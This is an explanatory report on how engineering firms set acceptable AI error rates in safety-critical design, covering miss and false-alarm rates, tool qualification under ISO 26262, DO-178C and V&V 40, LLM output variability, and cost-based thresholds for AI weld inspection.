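# Matching AI error tolerance to the stakes in safety-critical engineering design

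## Where AI enters engineering design and what counts as an error

Safety-critical engineering is the design and manufacture of products whose failure can hurt people or do serious damage, such as aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear reactors. Engineers in these fields now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of this work, including checking written requirements, drafting shapes and code, estimating stresses and inspecting newly made parts for flaws. The product itself doesn't have to contain AI. For example, a car with no AI on board may have a bracket whose geometry came from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text.

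All of these tools make mistakes. Firms tolerate many mistakes in some tasks and hardly any in others. This is sensible in principle, because no branch of engineering works to zero risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines risk as the frequency of harm combined with its severity, and calls a system safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting, so an airliner and the same aircraft in military service have different ones. Designers then try to divide the tolerated risk among subsystems and components. An AI error in the design office matters to the extent that it uses up part of that tolerated risk.

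### One bracket, from requirements to inspection

Work on a welded steel bracket that holds a car's brake pedal, for example, begins with written requirements for the force it must withstand, the space it may fill and the years it must last. An engineer can ask an LLM to check these for gaps and ambiguities. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) gave that job to ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the best Anthropic model caught a median of 47% of the problems that human experts had marked.

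Next, in hazard analysis, engineers list the ways the part could cause harm (the pedal comes loose under hard braking, say), judge how severe and how likely each one is, and decide how to reduce the risk. AI-written text can end up in these risk assessments too, and *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026), a review of the field, lists them among the documents where delegating judgement to software is most troubling. The car's brake controller is an electronic unit with its own software, and its functions receive an integrity level at this stage. This is a grade, given under a safety standard, that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function. The general scale runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (SIL stands for safety integrity level), though the car industry has its own scale. The National Academies give traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's fly-by-wire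 controls as an example of SIL 4.

The next stage is the design itself. *The Intelligent Workflow* (Grosser, 2025), based on a year of interviews with engineers, founders and researchers, describes software that takes in loads, materials and manufacturing limits and generates thousands of candidate shapes for the engineer to choose from. An LLM can also write a program that builds the geometry in a computer-aided design (CAD) system. For the brake controller, an LLM can draft code, and AI now reviews circuit diagrams as well. In *DRCY*, Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) present a system, sold by their employer, that fetches the manufacturer's datasheet for each component and compares it with the diagram pin by pin, which conventional design tools do not do.

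Simulation follows, or more often runs alongside. The usual method divides the bracket into thousands of small elements and computes the stress in each, which is accurate but slow. A surrogate model, trained on earlier simulations, predicts the result almost instantly. Grosser rates the accuracy of such surrogates as variable and recommends them for early screening, and the conventional solver for the final check. A newer idea is to let an LLM agent (an LLM that can operate other software) run the analysis tools. *DUCTILE* (2026) describes a trial of this in product development, but only two engineers took part and the trial did not cover geometry or meshing.

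At release, a responsible engineer signs off the drawing and the factory starts building from it. Robots weld the brackets. Cameras or X-ray equipment take pictures of the welds, and an image classifier sorts them into acceptable and suspect. Grosser mentions a BMW pilot project that uses AI to tailor quality checks in vehicle assembly. His paper relies on interviews and vendors' public descriptions, so it is better evidence of where AI is used than of how well it works.

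AI is used unevenly along this chain, even in a project set up to try it. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, took a segment of an aluminium wing spar through structural analysis and split the work into 17 units, each with its own rule for what AI could do and what would check it. Conventional tools did everything in six units. In another six, a person made the judgement with AI-compiled evidence available, and in four, a person accepted or rejected material that AI had produced or helped to draft. The remaining unit was the CAD program, the only AI output that was accepted on an automatic check alone, meaning a test by conventional software without human judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program, which passed all 23 checks at the first attempt, but Tan notes that one success does not show how often the model would succeed again.

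### Why release changes the cost of an error

Before the bracket design is released, an engineer who spots that a wall is too thin can fix it by changing a number and rerunning the analysis. After release, the fix may also involve press tools, stocks of parts and, before long, cars on the road.

Shefa and colleagues cite studies estimating how the cost of correcting a faulty requirement rises as a project progresses. If the correction costs one unit while engineers are still writing requirements, it costs about 8 in design, 20 at manufacturing, 100 at integration and test, and over 1,500 once the system is in operation. The studies date from 2004 and 2008 and did not involve AI, so the multipliers are best read as orders of magnitude. Dumont and colleagues make the same point about circuit boards, where a fault found after fabrication requires a new physical version and can delay a product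 by months.

Late design errors are also harder to catch. Reviews, simulations and tests can still catch a mistake in an early draft, but few checks remain once the drawing is released. Factory inspection compares each bracket with the drawing, so a perfectly made copy of a bad design passes. A design error also affects more cars than an inspection error. If an inspection system overlooks one cracked weld, one car has a bad bracket, whereas a wall drawn too thin goes into every car of that model. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) lists closeness to production among the factors that determine how severe the risk of an AI design error is, along with the product, its application, the autonomy of the AI and whether people check the output.

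### Misses, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

Checking tasks have two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a real defect, hazard or design fault that the AI or a person passes as acceptable. A false alarm, or false positive, is something acceptable that the AI or a person flags as faulty. A miss becomes an escape only if every later check also fails to catch it and the defect leaves the factory or enters the released design.

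The base rate is the share of items that are actually defective. Suppose an AI inspector checks 10,000 welds, of which 100 are defective, a base rate of 1%. It catches 90% of the defective welds and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The table below, called a confusion matrix, shows the results. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | AI flags the weld | AI passes the weld |
|---|---|---|
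| Weld is defective (100) | 90 correct detections | 10 misses |
| Weld is sound (9,900) | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct passes |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, which for the AI is (90 + 9,405) / 10,000, or about 95%. A system that passed every weld without inspecting it would have a higher accuracy, 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 sound welds, even though it would miss all 100 defective ones.

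The solution is to report the two errors separately, each as a share of the welds where it could occur. The inspector misses 10 of 100 defective welds, a miss rate of 10%, and flags 495 of 9,900 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. Neither rate depends on how common defects are, but the chance that a flag is correct does. Of the 585 welds flagged here, 90 are defective, or about 15%. If the factory improves until only one weld in a thousand is defective, the same inspector flags about 509 welds to find 9 defective ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct, even though its error rates haven't changed.

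Shefa and colleagues had experts grade 13 requirements from a NASA robotics challenge against nine quality criteria. The experts found a problem in about 26% of the 117 yes-or-no judgements, so a model that rubber-stamped everything would be 74% accurate. Claude Opus 4.7, run 100 times, also had a median accuracy of 74%. Its median detection rate was 33%, and it wrongly flagged a median of 11% of the sound cases. On those medians, a typical run finds about 10 of some 30 problems and raises about 10 false alarms. Anthropic has released stronger models since, though the study also found that newer models did not reliably do better than older ones at this task. The sample is small, and the models had no examples or special training, but the result shows that a model can match this accuracy figure while missing most of the problems.

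A second check reduces escapes, but by less if it tends to fail on the same items as the first. If a human inspector catches 8 of the 10 defective welds that the AI missed, 2 escape. More escape if the cracks that are faint to the AI are also faint to the human. Using a second AI as the check has the same weakness. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated.

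This vocabulary also fits tasks in which AI produces something, such as geometry, a calculation or code, with one adjustment. The AI may introduce the fault itself, rather than sorting good items from bad, and the miss happens later, when a reviewer or a test passes the draft. Grosser warns of designs that look plausible and satisfy every visible constraint but break a hidden one, such as fatigue life. Göpfert and colleagues add a related case, in which the AI neglects a requirement so obvious to people that nobody wrote it down. Such faults are hard to count because finding them requires knowledge that the written specification left out.

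### Verification, validation and "human validation"

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product matches its specification, from validation, which checks that the specified product is the right one for its purpose. Measuring the bracket's weld against the drawing is verification. Finding out whether the bracket holds when a heavy driver stamps on the pedal in an emergency is validation. A bracket can pass verification and fail validation if whoever wrote the requirements underestimated the force. The National Academies describe the traditional process for safety-critical systems as a V-model, which runs from requirements through design to testing and customer acceptance and aims to find errors as early as possible.

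Automatic checks work best in verification. The 23 checks in Tan's wing-spar study covered features such as the outline, holes, stiffeners and surface areas, each within a set tolerance. Passing them established that the geometry matched an approved formal description. Tan left a separate human review to judge whether that description captured everything the engineers needed. In the stress analysis, the computed stresses looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence that the results had stopped changing as the mesh of elements grew finer. The workflow therefore did not record a pass on those criteria and referred them to an engineer for judgement.

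"Human validation", a phrase common in writing about AI, is much looser than either term. It usually means that a person looked at the output and accepted it, which could mean a full verification against the specification, a considered judgment of fitness for purpose, or a quick glance. This report uses "validation layer" to mean a human check placed before, beside or after an AI output, by someone with authority to change or reject it. As Tan points out, a recorded acceptance does not make the output correct, and people are prone to accept what a machine gives them.

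### How firms and engineers decide what to hand over

*Pragmatic by Design* (2026), the largest recent survey on the subject, covers 300 product development, engineering and technology leaders. It is by L&T Technology Services, which sells engineering services, and MIT Technology Review Insights, the custom publishing division of *MIT Technology Review*. According to the press release, *Nine in ten product engineering leaders plan to increase AI investment* (2026), the respondents all worked in the United States, at organisations with revenue of at least $500 million, and answered in December 2025 and January 2026.

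The survey found that product engineers are adopting layered AI systems with "distinct trust thresholds" because decisions about physical products can't be rolled back after release. Nine in ten leaders plan to spend more on AI over the next one to two years, most often by no more than 25%, and 73% expect AI to take on routine engineering work. The survey did not measure how often the AI was wrong, and leaders who report having thresholds may not be able to say what they are.

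In *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 hardware and software engineers at a large chip manufacturer. Accuracy was not the engineers' main worry about generative AI, although the researchers had expected it to be. Seven engineers had opinions about accuracy, none thought inaccuracy a reason to avoid the tools, and all had other complaints that bothered them more, such as misread tables or answers too generic to use.

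Their reason was that their work was already checked extensively. In chip design, verification and validation take up more than half of the development effort, and an AI's code goes through the same reviews and tests as a colleague's. So the engineers asked for one function at a time, which kept each piece small enough to check. One of them found that 10 to 20 lines came out well while 100 lines could go "off the rails". Interviewees largely considered it inappropriate to ask for a whole application, since that would defeat the practices they relied on to catch mistakes. The rule depends on whether an engineer can check the piece, not on how often the tool errs.

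There are reasons to be wary of the result. The authors work at Intel, most of them in its research arm, and the tools were the manufacturer's own. The researchers picked heavy users, so they would not have interviewed an engineer who had given up on AI because it was so often wrong. Interviews also cannot show how many errors the reviews and tests stopped. Still, the account is more specific than the survey, and it places the decision, unexpectedly, with individual engineers, who make it function by function.

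*Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* insists that accountability for designs and analyses stays with people, but leaves open which people, and who decides how wrong an AI may be in each task and on what grounds. In the wing-spar study, a single researcher approved the acceptance criteria and then judged whatever the criteria could not settle. At the chip manufacturer, whoever was writing the code decided, and in the surveyed firms somebody in management presumably does. Standards bodies, regulators and customers also have a claim to a say, as do the people who will drive the car when the part is something like the brake-pedal bracket.

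## Grading a task by what its errors can cause

Engineers relied on fallible software long before language models. A compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a processor, can mistranslate a line, and a simulation program can miscalculate a stress. Safety standards in several industries therefore include a procedure for deciding how much evidence a team needs before it acts on a tool's output.

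These procedures grade each use of a tool rather than the tool itself. The grade depends on how bad the consequences of an error would be, how much the decision relies on the tool's output, and how likely a later step is to catch the error. The same language model can therefore have a much higher grade for writing brake software than for summarising meeting notes.

### Cars: tool confidence levels

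ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Part 8 covers confidence in software tools. ZVEI, the German association of electrical and electronic manufacturers, explains how to apply it in *Best Practice Guideline Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016). The guideline predates the 2018 edition of the standard, but *Tool qualification*, a guide from the software vendor itemis, gives the same grades.

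The team first rates the tool impact (TI). The rating is TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the product nor cause the tool to miss one. Otherwise, it is TI2.

Next comes tool error detection (TD), the team's confidence that something in the tool or in the surrounding process will prevent or catch the wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 low. The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

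| | TD1 (high confidence) | TD2 (medium) | TD3 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 (no possible effect on safety) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 (possible effect on safety) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no further evidence. At TCL2 and TCL3 the team must carry out tool qualification, which means collecting evidence that it can rely on the tool for the stated use. ISO 26262 offers four methods:

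- a record of successful use of the tool
- evidence that the tool's maker followed a structured development process
- validation of the tool, for example with a suite of test cases
- development of the tool itself to a safety standard

The severity of the possible harm enters the scheme only at this point. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, the standard marks each tool qualification method as recommended or highly recommended depending on the tool confidence level (TCL) and the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of the function under development. Engineers assign the ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest), after a hazard analysis.

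ZVEI gives the example of a program that generates C code from a model of the software. The generator can insert an error into the code, so it is rated TI2. If nobody tests the code systematically, the error detection rating is TD3 and the result is TCL3. If the team fully verifies the code with tests, reviews and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it), the detection rating is TD1 and the result is TCL1.

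A third arrangement in ZVEI's table is to run a second, redundant generator and compare the two results. This also earns TCL1, on the grounds that both tools are unlikely to fail in the same way. That argument is much weaker for two language models, given the correlated errors in the study that Tan cites. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the wider point that engineers can't simply assume that independently developed versions of a program fail independently.

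### Aircraft: inserting an error or failing to detect one

In aviation, DO-178C covers the development of airborne software and defines when a tool needs qualifying, while DO-330 sets out what the qualification involves. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a clarification by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group with no regulatory authority, states that a team must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output.

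When qualification is necessary, the level depends on which of three criteria the tool meets. Under criterion 1, the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example. Under criterion 3, the tool can only fail to detect an error, as with a program that checks source code against a coding standard. Criterion 2 also covers tools that could fail to detect an error, but the team uses their results to justify cutting some other check as well.

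The criterion and the level of the software together set the tool qualification level (TQL). Software levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D. Rapita Systems, a maker of verification tools, gives the full table:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could fail to detect an error, and replaces other checks too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
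| Criterion 3: could fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most demanding tool qualification level. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives at that level and 14 at TQL-5, where most tools fall. A team can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without any evidence of how its maker developed it.

The middle row exists because DO-178C relies on several verification filters in succession. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that using a tool this way in effect removes one filter, so at levels A and B the team needs more confidence in the tool. Suppose a tool proves that source code is free of a certain kind of fault. Criterion 3 applies if the team claims only that, but criterion 2 applies if it also cites the proof to justify skipping some testing.

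Aviation and the car industry treat a missed error differently. Both give the top grade to a code generator for the most critical software if its output is unchecked. But ZVEI also gives a static analysis tool the top grade, TCL3, if no other test looks for the errors it might miss, whereas a similar tool in aviation usually needs only TQL-5 because DO-178C already prescribes other checks. To get a lower grade for the tool, a car maker has to show that later steps would catch those errors.

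### Medical devices: influence and consequence

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computer models used to evaluate medical devices, such as a simulation of the stresses in a hip implant. A team using the standard states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. The team then rates model influence, which is how much the model counts in the decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong.

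Together, the two factors give the model risk. A team rates each factor as, say, low, medium or high and reads the combined risk from a grid. The ratings are not numbers, so this is not multiplication, although people often describe it that way. The higher the risk, the more testing the model needs. Later checks are not rated separately, but an independent measurement lowers the model's influence because it provides other evidence.

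In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this idea to AI in guidance on drugs and biological products. The guidance has seven steps. A company defines its question and the model's role, then assesses the risk from the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. It plans, carries out and documents tests in proportion to that risk, and finally judges whether the model is adequate for its role. In one FDA example, a factory uses AI to judge from images whether vials hold the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could harm patients, but the factory also measures a sample of vials before release, so the decision does not rest on the AI alone.

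The FDA issued the document as a draft for comment, so anyone relying on it should check whether a final version has replaced it. Even final FDA guidance is not binding. Neither the draft nor the FDA's 2023 guidance on computer models of devices directly addresses the use of a language model to help design a device such as an infusion pump. The draft is about drugs, and the 2023 guidance, which builds on V&V 40, covers models based on physics and excludes those learned purely from data. Device engineers can still borrow the reasoning of either document.

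### One language model, two grades

Suppose an LLM drafts test cases for the software in the brake controller. Each case gives inputs, such as pedal position and wheel speed, and the response the controller should produce. The danger is that if the LLM leaves out a case or writes the wrong expected response, a faulty controller can pass the tests.

In the first arrangement, an engineer reviews every case against the requirements. The engineer also confirms that every requirement has enough cases, because reading the existing cases would not reveal those the LLM never wrote. In the second arrangement, the team runs whatever the LLM produces without review.

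Under ISO 26262, the tool impact is TI2 with or without a thorough review. With one, the team can argue for TD1, which gives TCL1, so the tool needs no qualification. Without one, the rating is TD3 and the result is TCL3 if no later step would find the faults that the tests missed. A review of only some of the cases might earn TD2, but the team would have to justify that rating.

For an aircraft's brake controller at level A, the LLM again needs no qualification if the team reviews its output. Without that review, it falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. Pothon describes a closely similar tool that turns test cases into test procedures. If the team then cuts back its code reviews because all the tests pass, the LLM falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4.

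V&V 40 was written for simulations, so applying it to an LLM is an analogy. For an infusion pump, the decision consequence is high whether or not engineers review the LLM's cases, because a software fault could cause an overdose. The LLM's influence is low while engineers review its cases and high once they stop.

In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme with the same structure specifically for language models. It combines four levels of autonomy, from "assisted" to "fully automated", with three levels of impact. They rate drafting test cases as medium risk where human validation remains possible, and highly autonomous uses whose outputs directly affect verification results as high risk.

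| Scheme | Every case reviewed | Review dropped |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1: no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3: qualification at the strictest level |
| DO-178C and DO-330, level A | No qualification | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team cuts other checks too |
| ASME V&V 40 (by analogy) | Low influence, high consequence: medium risk on a typical grid | High influence, high consequence: high risk |
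| Otten and colleagues | Medium risk | High risk |

The LLM is the same in both columns. A newer model with half as many errors would not by itself change any entry, because the ratings do not depend on how often the tool is wrong. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025), which describes a framework for writing car software with language models, compares candidate models by their benchmark scores. Those scores are a reasonable basis for choosing a model, but a high score does not lower the model's TCL.

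A change to the process can raise a tool's grade even if the tool stays the same. ZVEI warns that removing one tool from a chain may invalidate the argument for another tool's confidence level. A manager who cancels the review to save time therefore raises the LLM's grade, probably without realizing it.

### Why the grades contain no error rate

None of these schemes sets a percentage accuracy that an LLM must reach to draft tests at ASIL D, because of how safety engineers think about design mistakes.

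Electronic parts fail at random, so nobody can predict when a particular resistor will burn out, but a manufacturer can estimate a failure rate by observing thousands of them. A mistake in software is a systematic fault. Like the bracket wall drawn too thin, it is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise.

Standards deal with systematic faults by requiring rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that software assurance generally aims to show that the software meets its specification. If a mathematical proof isn't feasible, engineers combine weaker methods such as testing, static analysis and manual review. As the stakes rise, they need different methods of development and justification, not just more effort with the usual ones.

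Safety targets for a whole system can be numerical. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour. But engineers do not break such a target down into a permitted number of wrong test cases per thousand. In design work, "near-perfect accuracy" usually refers to a list of required activities and records. Error rates are more useful where there are many similar items, as in weld inspection, and a team can collect enough results to support the figure.

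The approach has a good record on verification. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves and cite the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an egregious case, because the requirements did not address the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Their claim is an expert summary with no accident count to support it, and it describes work done by people with conventional tools.

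It also suggests that tool qualification protects the stage of engineering that already works best. The serious failures have begun in the requirements or the hazard analysis. When an LLM helps write these, a reviewer has less to compare its output with than when it writes test cases from approved requirements.

### What makes a language model hard to qualify

A team that drops the review has to qualify the LLM. Under DO-178C, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, qualification aims to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces. Two of the four qualification methods in ISO 26262 are of little use for a commercial LLM, because its developers did not build it to a car safety standard and seldom show customers enough of their development process to serve as evidence. The other two methods, a record of use and validation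 by testing, assume that the tool will keep behaving as it did before.

Suzuki (2026) tested that assumption in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. The task was to judge whether public FDA documents on blood glucose meters met a given requirement, and to quote the evidence. Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two commercial services, for a total of 14 deployments. Each deployment received 70 prompts, repeated in identical form five times on each of two days.

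All 14 deployments gave different assessments across runs for at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one label, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied". One requirement was that a study use at least two meters and take at least ten measurements per glucose level with each. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run and "Not satisfied" in the next, citing different studies from the same document. Over a single day, it changed its label on 11 of the 70 prompts and the passages it cited on 23. The least stable deployment, an OpenAI model accessed through Microsoft's Azure, changed its label on 18.

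The usual remedy for inconsistent answers is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. Eight deployments rejected that setting, and it has no effect on Google's models, according to the company's documentation. At zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed its label on 4 prompts through Anthropic's own service, but on none through Amazon's. A qualification record that names only the model therefore leaves out the service, which also affects the answers.

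Suzuki measured consistency, not accuracy, so these figures don't show how often the models were wrong. A tool can give the same wrong answer every time. But variation undermines the evidence for qualification, because an LLM that passes a test once may fail it the next time. A team that changes something, such as the prompt, also needs many repeated runs to tell whether the change caused a different assessment.

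Models also change without notice. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but its labels for one or two prompts differed between the days, even though the model name had not changed. A one-day validation would have shown no variation in its labels. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) lists changing model versions as one reason to doubt that a certification would remain valid.

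Even conventional tools can be hard to qualify. *ESBMC* (2026) surveys a program that uses mathematical methods to find errors in software, and discusses what qualifying it under DO-330 would take. Developers would need a system to ensure that they used only the qualified version, and each release that changed the program's capabilities might need qualifying again. A company can keep an old version of such a program on its own computers, but the provider of a commercial LLM controls which version its customers use.

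The lack of a specification is harder to overcome. To qualify a tool under DO-330, its user must write down what the tool is supposed to do, and at TQL-4 and above the tool's requirements must describe all its functions. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose LLM. The National Academies similarly point out that when a product contains a learned component, the component's training data is in effect its specification, which is always incomplete because no data set covers every possible input.

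An LLM tool is easier to qualify at TQL-5, where the user has to specify only the functions it needs and test them in the setting where the tool will work. A team could specify, for example, "Draft test cases for requirements written in this template." But Otten and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt's wording can substantially change an LLM's output. Tests on one project's requirements may therefore be weak evidence of how well the tool will handle the next project's.

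### Assuring the model

Some recent work tries to remove these obstacles one at a time. Suzuki built a document-assessment system that always gives the same output for the same input. Much of the variation in a model's output comes from the way servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch affects how the computer rounds numbers, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which word the model produces. To avoid this, Suzuki ran an openly available model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single graphics processor with software that makes each result independent of the batch.

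Across 700 answers to the same 70 prompts, all answers to a given prompt were identical, character for character. When eight programs sent requests at once with the batch protection switched off, the full answer varied on 58 prompts and the label varied on 5. Switching the protection on made that run take 18% longer.

The complete system also extracts text from documents and searches for relevant passages. Suzuki ran it on 337 documents and 776 combinations of device and requirement, then repeated the work with interruptions, in a different order, and on another machine with the same model of processor. Every intermediate result matched. A different model of graphics processor changed the output, so a team's validation record should include the hardware.

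This deals with varying output and silent updates if a company is willing to run its own model. It does not show that the assessments are right, and Suzuki says that reproducibility is not enough for validation.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) present their tool, which uses LLMs to carry out Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts. They applied the method to the tool itself and found hazards such as an unlogged call to the LLM, results attributed to the wrong model version, and a report sent out with errors unresolved.

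They turned the results into 29 principles and tied each to a place in the program's code. For example, the tool records the model, its version and its settings on every run, and it will not produce a PDF or send an email until the analysis passes eight automatic checks. An engineer can override the block only by giving a written reason.

The 21 principles that govern how the LLM writes its analysis raised its average safety score on 20 adversarial prompts from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect. The higher score shows that the LLM behaved more carefully, but not that it found more of the real hazards. The eight checks cover problems like vague wording, unverified standards and missing links, so a well-written analysis could pass them all and still overlook a hazard. The researchers also report that an early result, in which the tool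 appeared to cover every principle, disappeared when they repeated the run under fixed settings.

Neither project reports a completed qualification under ISO 26262 or DO-330, but they provide some of the groundwork with a fixed configuration and an audit trail. TQL-5 looks conceivable for a narrow task with a self-hosted model. An LLM whose unreviewed code goes into level A software would need TQL-1, which has 76 objectives, and nothing in this work comes close to meeting that standard.

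### Checking the output instead

Leaving the LLM unqualified and verifying its output is more practical, and this approach is long established. The Forum for Aeronautical Software points out that aerospace projects normally use an unqualified compiler, because testing the finished software verifies the compiler's output. For an LLM, the approach works best where a result is hard to produce but easy to check.

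*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) applies this approach to railways. Equipment in the European Train Control System (ETCS) depends on track data that must satisfy many rules. The project expressed rules in B, a formal language that a conventional program called a solver can check mechanically. In the proposed workflow, the LLM makes suggestions, the solver checks them and an engineer confirms. A log records every suggestion with the solver's result, as part of the evidence for tool qualification under EN 50716, the railway software standard. Most of this workflow is still at the design stage.

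According to the paper, the solver can't catch an error that no rule covers, and a wrong rule lets errors through. An LLM helped draft the catalogue of 147 rules, so people must review them. The team's confidence in the LLM's later output depends on that review.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) warns more generally that a check is no longer independent if an LLM generates or changes the criteria for judging its own work. The paper sorts software-development steps by how easily someone can check the result and whether the effect is reversible. For irreversible steps, it recommends a strict check before the effect takes place or, if the result is hard to check, either human approval or no LLM while the process runs. It also suggests using the LLM earlier to write a conventional program that people can validate once and then run without the LLM.

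Test cases are criteria of this kind. If one LLM writes both the brake controller's code and its tests, it can misread a requirement the same way in both, and the faulty code will pass. The engineer who reviews the tests is then the only independent check, and a TD1 rating requires high confidence that the engineer will notice the error.

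## Setting the acceptable error rate from costs: the weld radiograph example

A firm that uses an AI model to inspect welds can calculate an acceptable error rate by counting the model's mistakes and putting a price on each kind. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues, 2025) works through this calculation for a model that reads X-ray images of welds (radiographs). ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the UK principle for how far a firm must reduce a risk. The researchers come from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and three universities.

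The weld radiograph paper relies on earlier research to show that a model can classify weld images. It examines when a firm should use one in place of a human inspector.

### Model risk and the price of a mistake

Model risk is the expected cost of acting on a model's wrong outputs. The term comes from banking, where regulators tightened their rules after misplaced trust in sophisticated models contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The calculation covers every combination of what is true and what the model reports:

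model risk = sum of [P(state) × P(output | state) × impact]

For welds, the state is the weld's true condition and the output is the model's classification. P(output | state) is the probability of that classification for a weld in that condition, and the impact is the resulting cost. Even an inaccurate model carries no model risk unless someone acts on its output. Suppose 5% of welds are cracked, the model passes 3% of cracked welds, and a missed crack costs £50,000. Missed cracks then cost an average of £75 per weld (0.05 × 0.03 × £50,000).

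The study deals with three defects: cracking, porosity (gas bubbles in the metal), and lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not reach all the way through the joint. Pressure vessel standards never permit cracking but allow some porosity, depending on its size.

An inspector's reading of one radiograph costs £350 in the study. The other prices depend on the defect:

| Defect | Repair | Average cost of failure if missed |
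|---|---|---|
| Lack of penetration | £3,000 | £97,500 |
| Cracking | £1,000 | £48,750 |
| Porosity | £500 | £9,750 |

The failure costs are averages because the researchers treated the consequences as uncertain. About three-quarters of failures are minor, such as a leak, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as a rupture, and average £240,000. The average cost of a failure from lack of penetration is therefore 0.75 × £50,000 + 0.25 × £240,000 = £97,500. A failure from cracking costs half as much, and one from porosity costs a tenth as much.

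### The threshold for a check

These prices determine how likely a defect must be before an inspection is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a weld lacks penetration. Passing the weld costs £97,500 × p on average. Sending it to an inspector costs £350 plus an average of £3,000 × p for repairs. Inspection is therefore cheaper when £94,500 × p is more than £350, which is true when p is above about 0.37% (1 in 270).

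The general rule is to flag an item when the probability of a defect times the cost a check would avoid is greater than the cost of the check. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains why this can mean acting as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, it can be sensible for a bank to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

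Standard training methods optimise for accuracy, which with two classes effectively puts the threshold at 50%. A model trained this way would pass a weld with a 40% chance of lacking penetration. The firm would accept an expected loss of £39,000 to avoid a £350 check.

Factories used a similar rule long before AI. According to Michel Baudin's blog post *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), the quality expert W. E. Deming compared the share of defective parts with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. It pays to inspect every part if the share is higher than this ratio, and none if it is lower. With the study's prices and equal numbers of each defect, the break-even share is about 0.7%. Above that level, a model is useful if it lets the firm inspect only some of the welds.

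### Handing uncertain welds to a person

A model with a reject option can leave an item unclassified and pass it to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when to do this in research on character recognition, published in 1957 and 1970.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version of the rule. If a wrong answer costs 1 and handing the case to a person costs 0.2, the model should answer "yes" when the probability is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and hand over everything in between. At 70%, for example, a "yes" has a 30% chance of being wrong, so its expected cost is 0.3, more than the 0.2 for asking a person.

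This version assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. With welds, a miss costs far more than an unnecessary repair, so the two thresholds are not symmetrical. Repairing a weld for lack of penetration without a check costs £3,000 whether or not the defect is real, and sending it to an inspector costs £350 + £3,000 × p. The inspector is the cheaper choice until p reaches about 88%. The same calculation for each defect, assuming that the weld either has that defect or is sound, gives these limits:

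| Possible defect | Pass the weld if the probability is below | Repair without a check if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of penetration | 0.37% | 88% |
| Cracking | 0.73% | 65% |
| Porosity | 3.8% | 30% |

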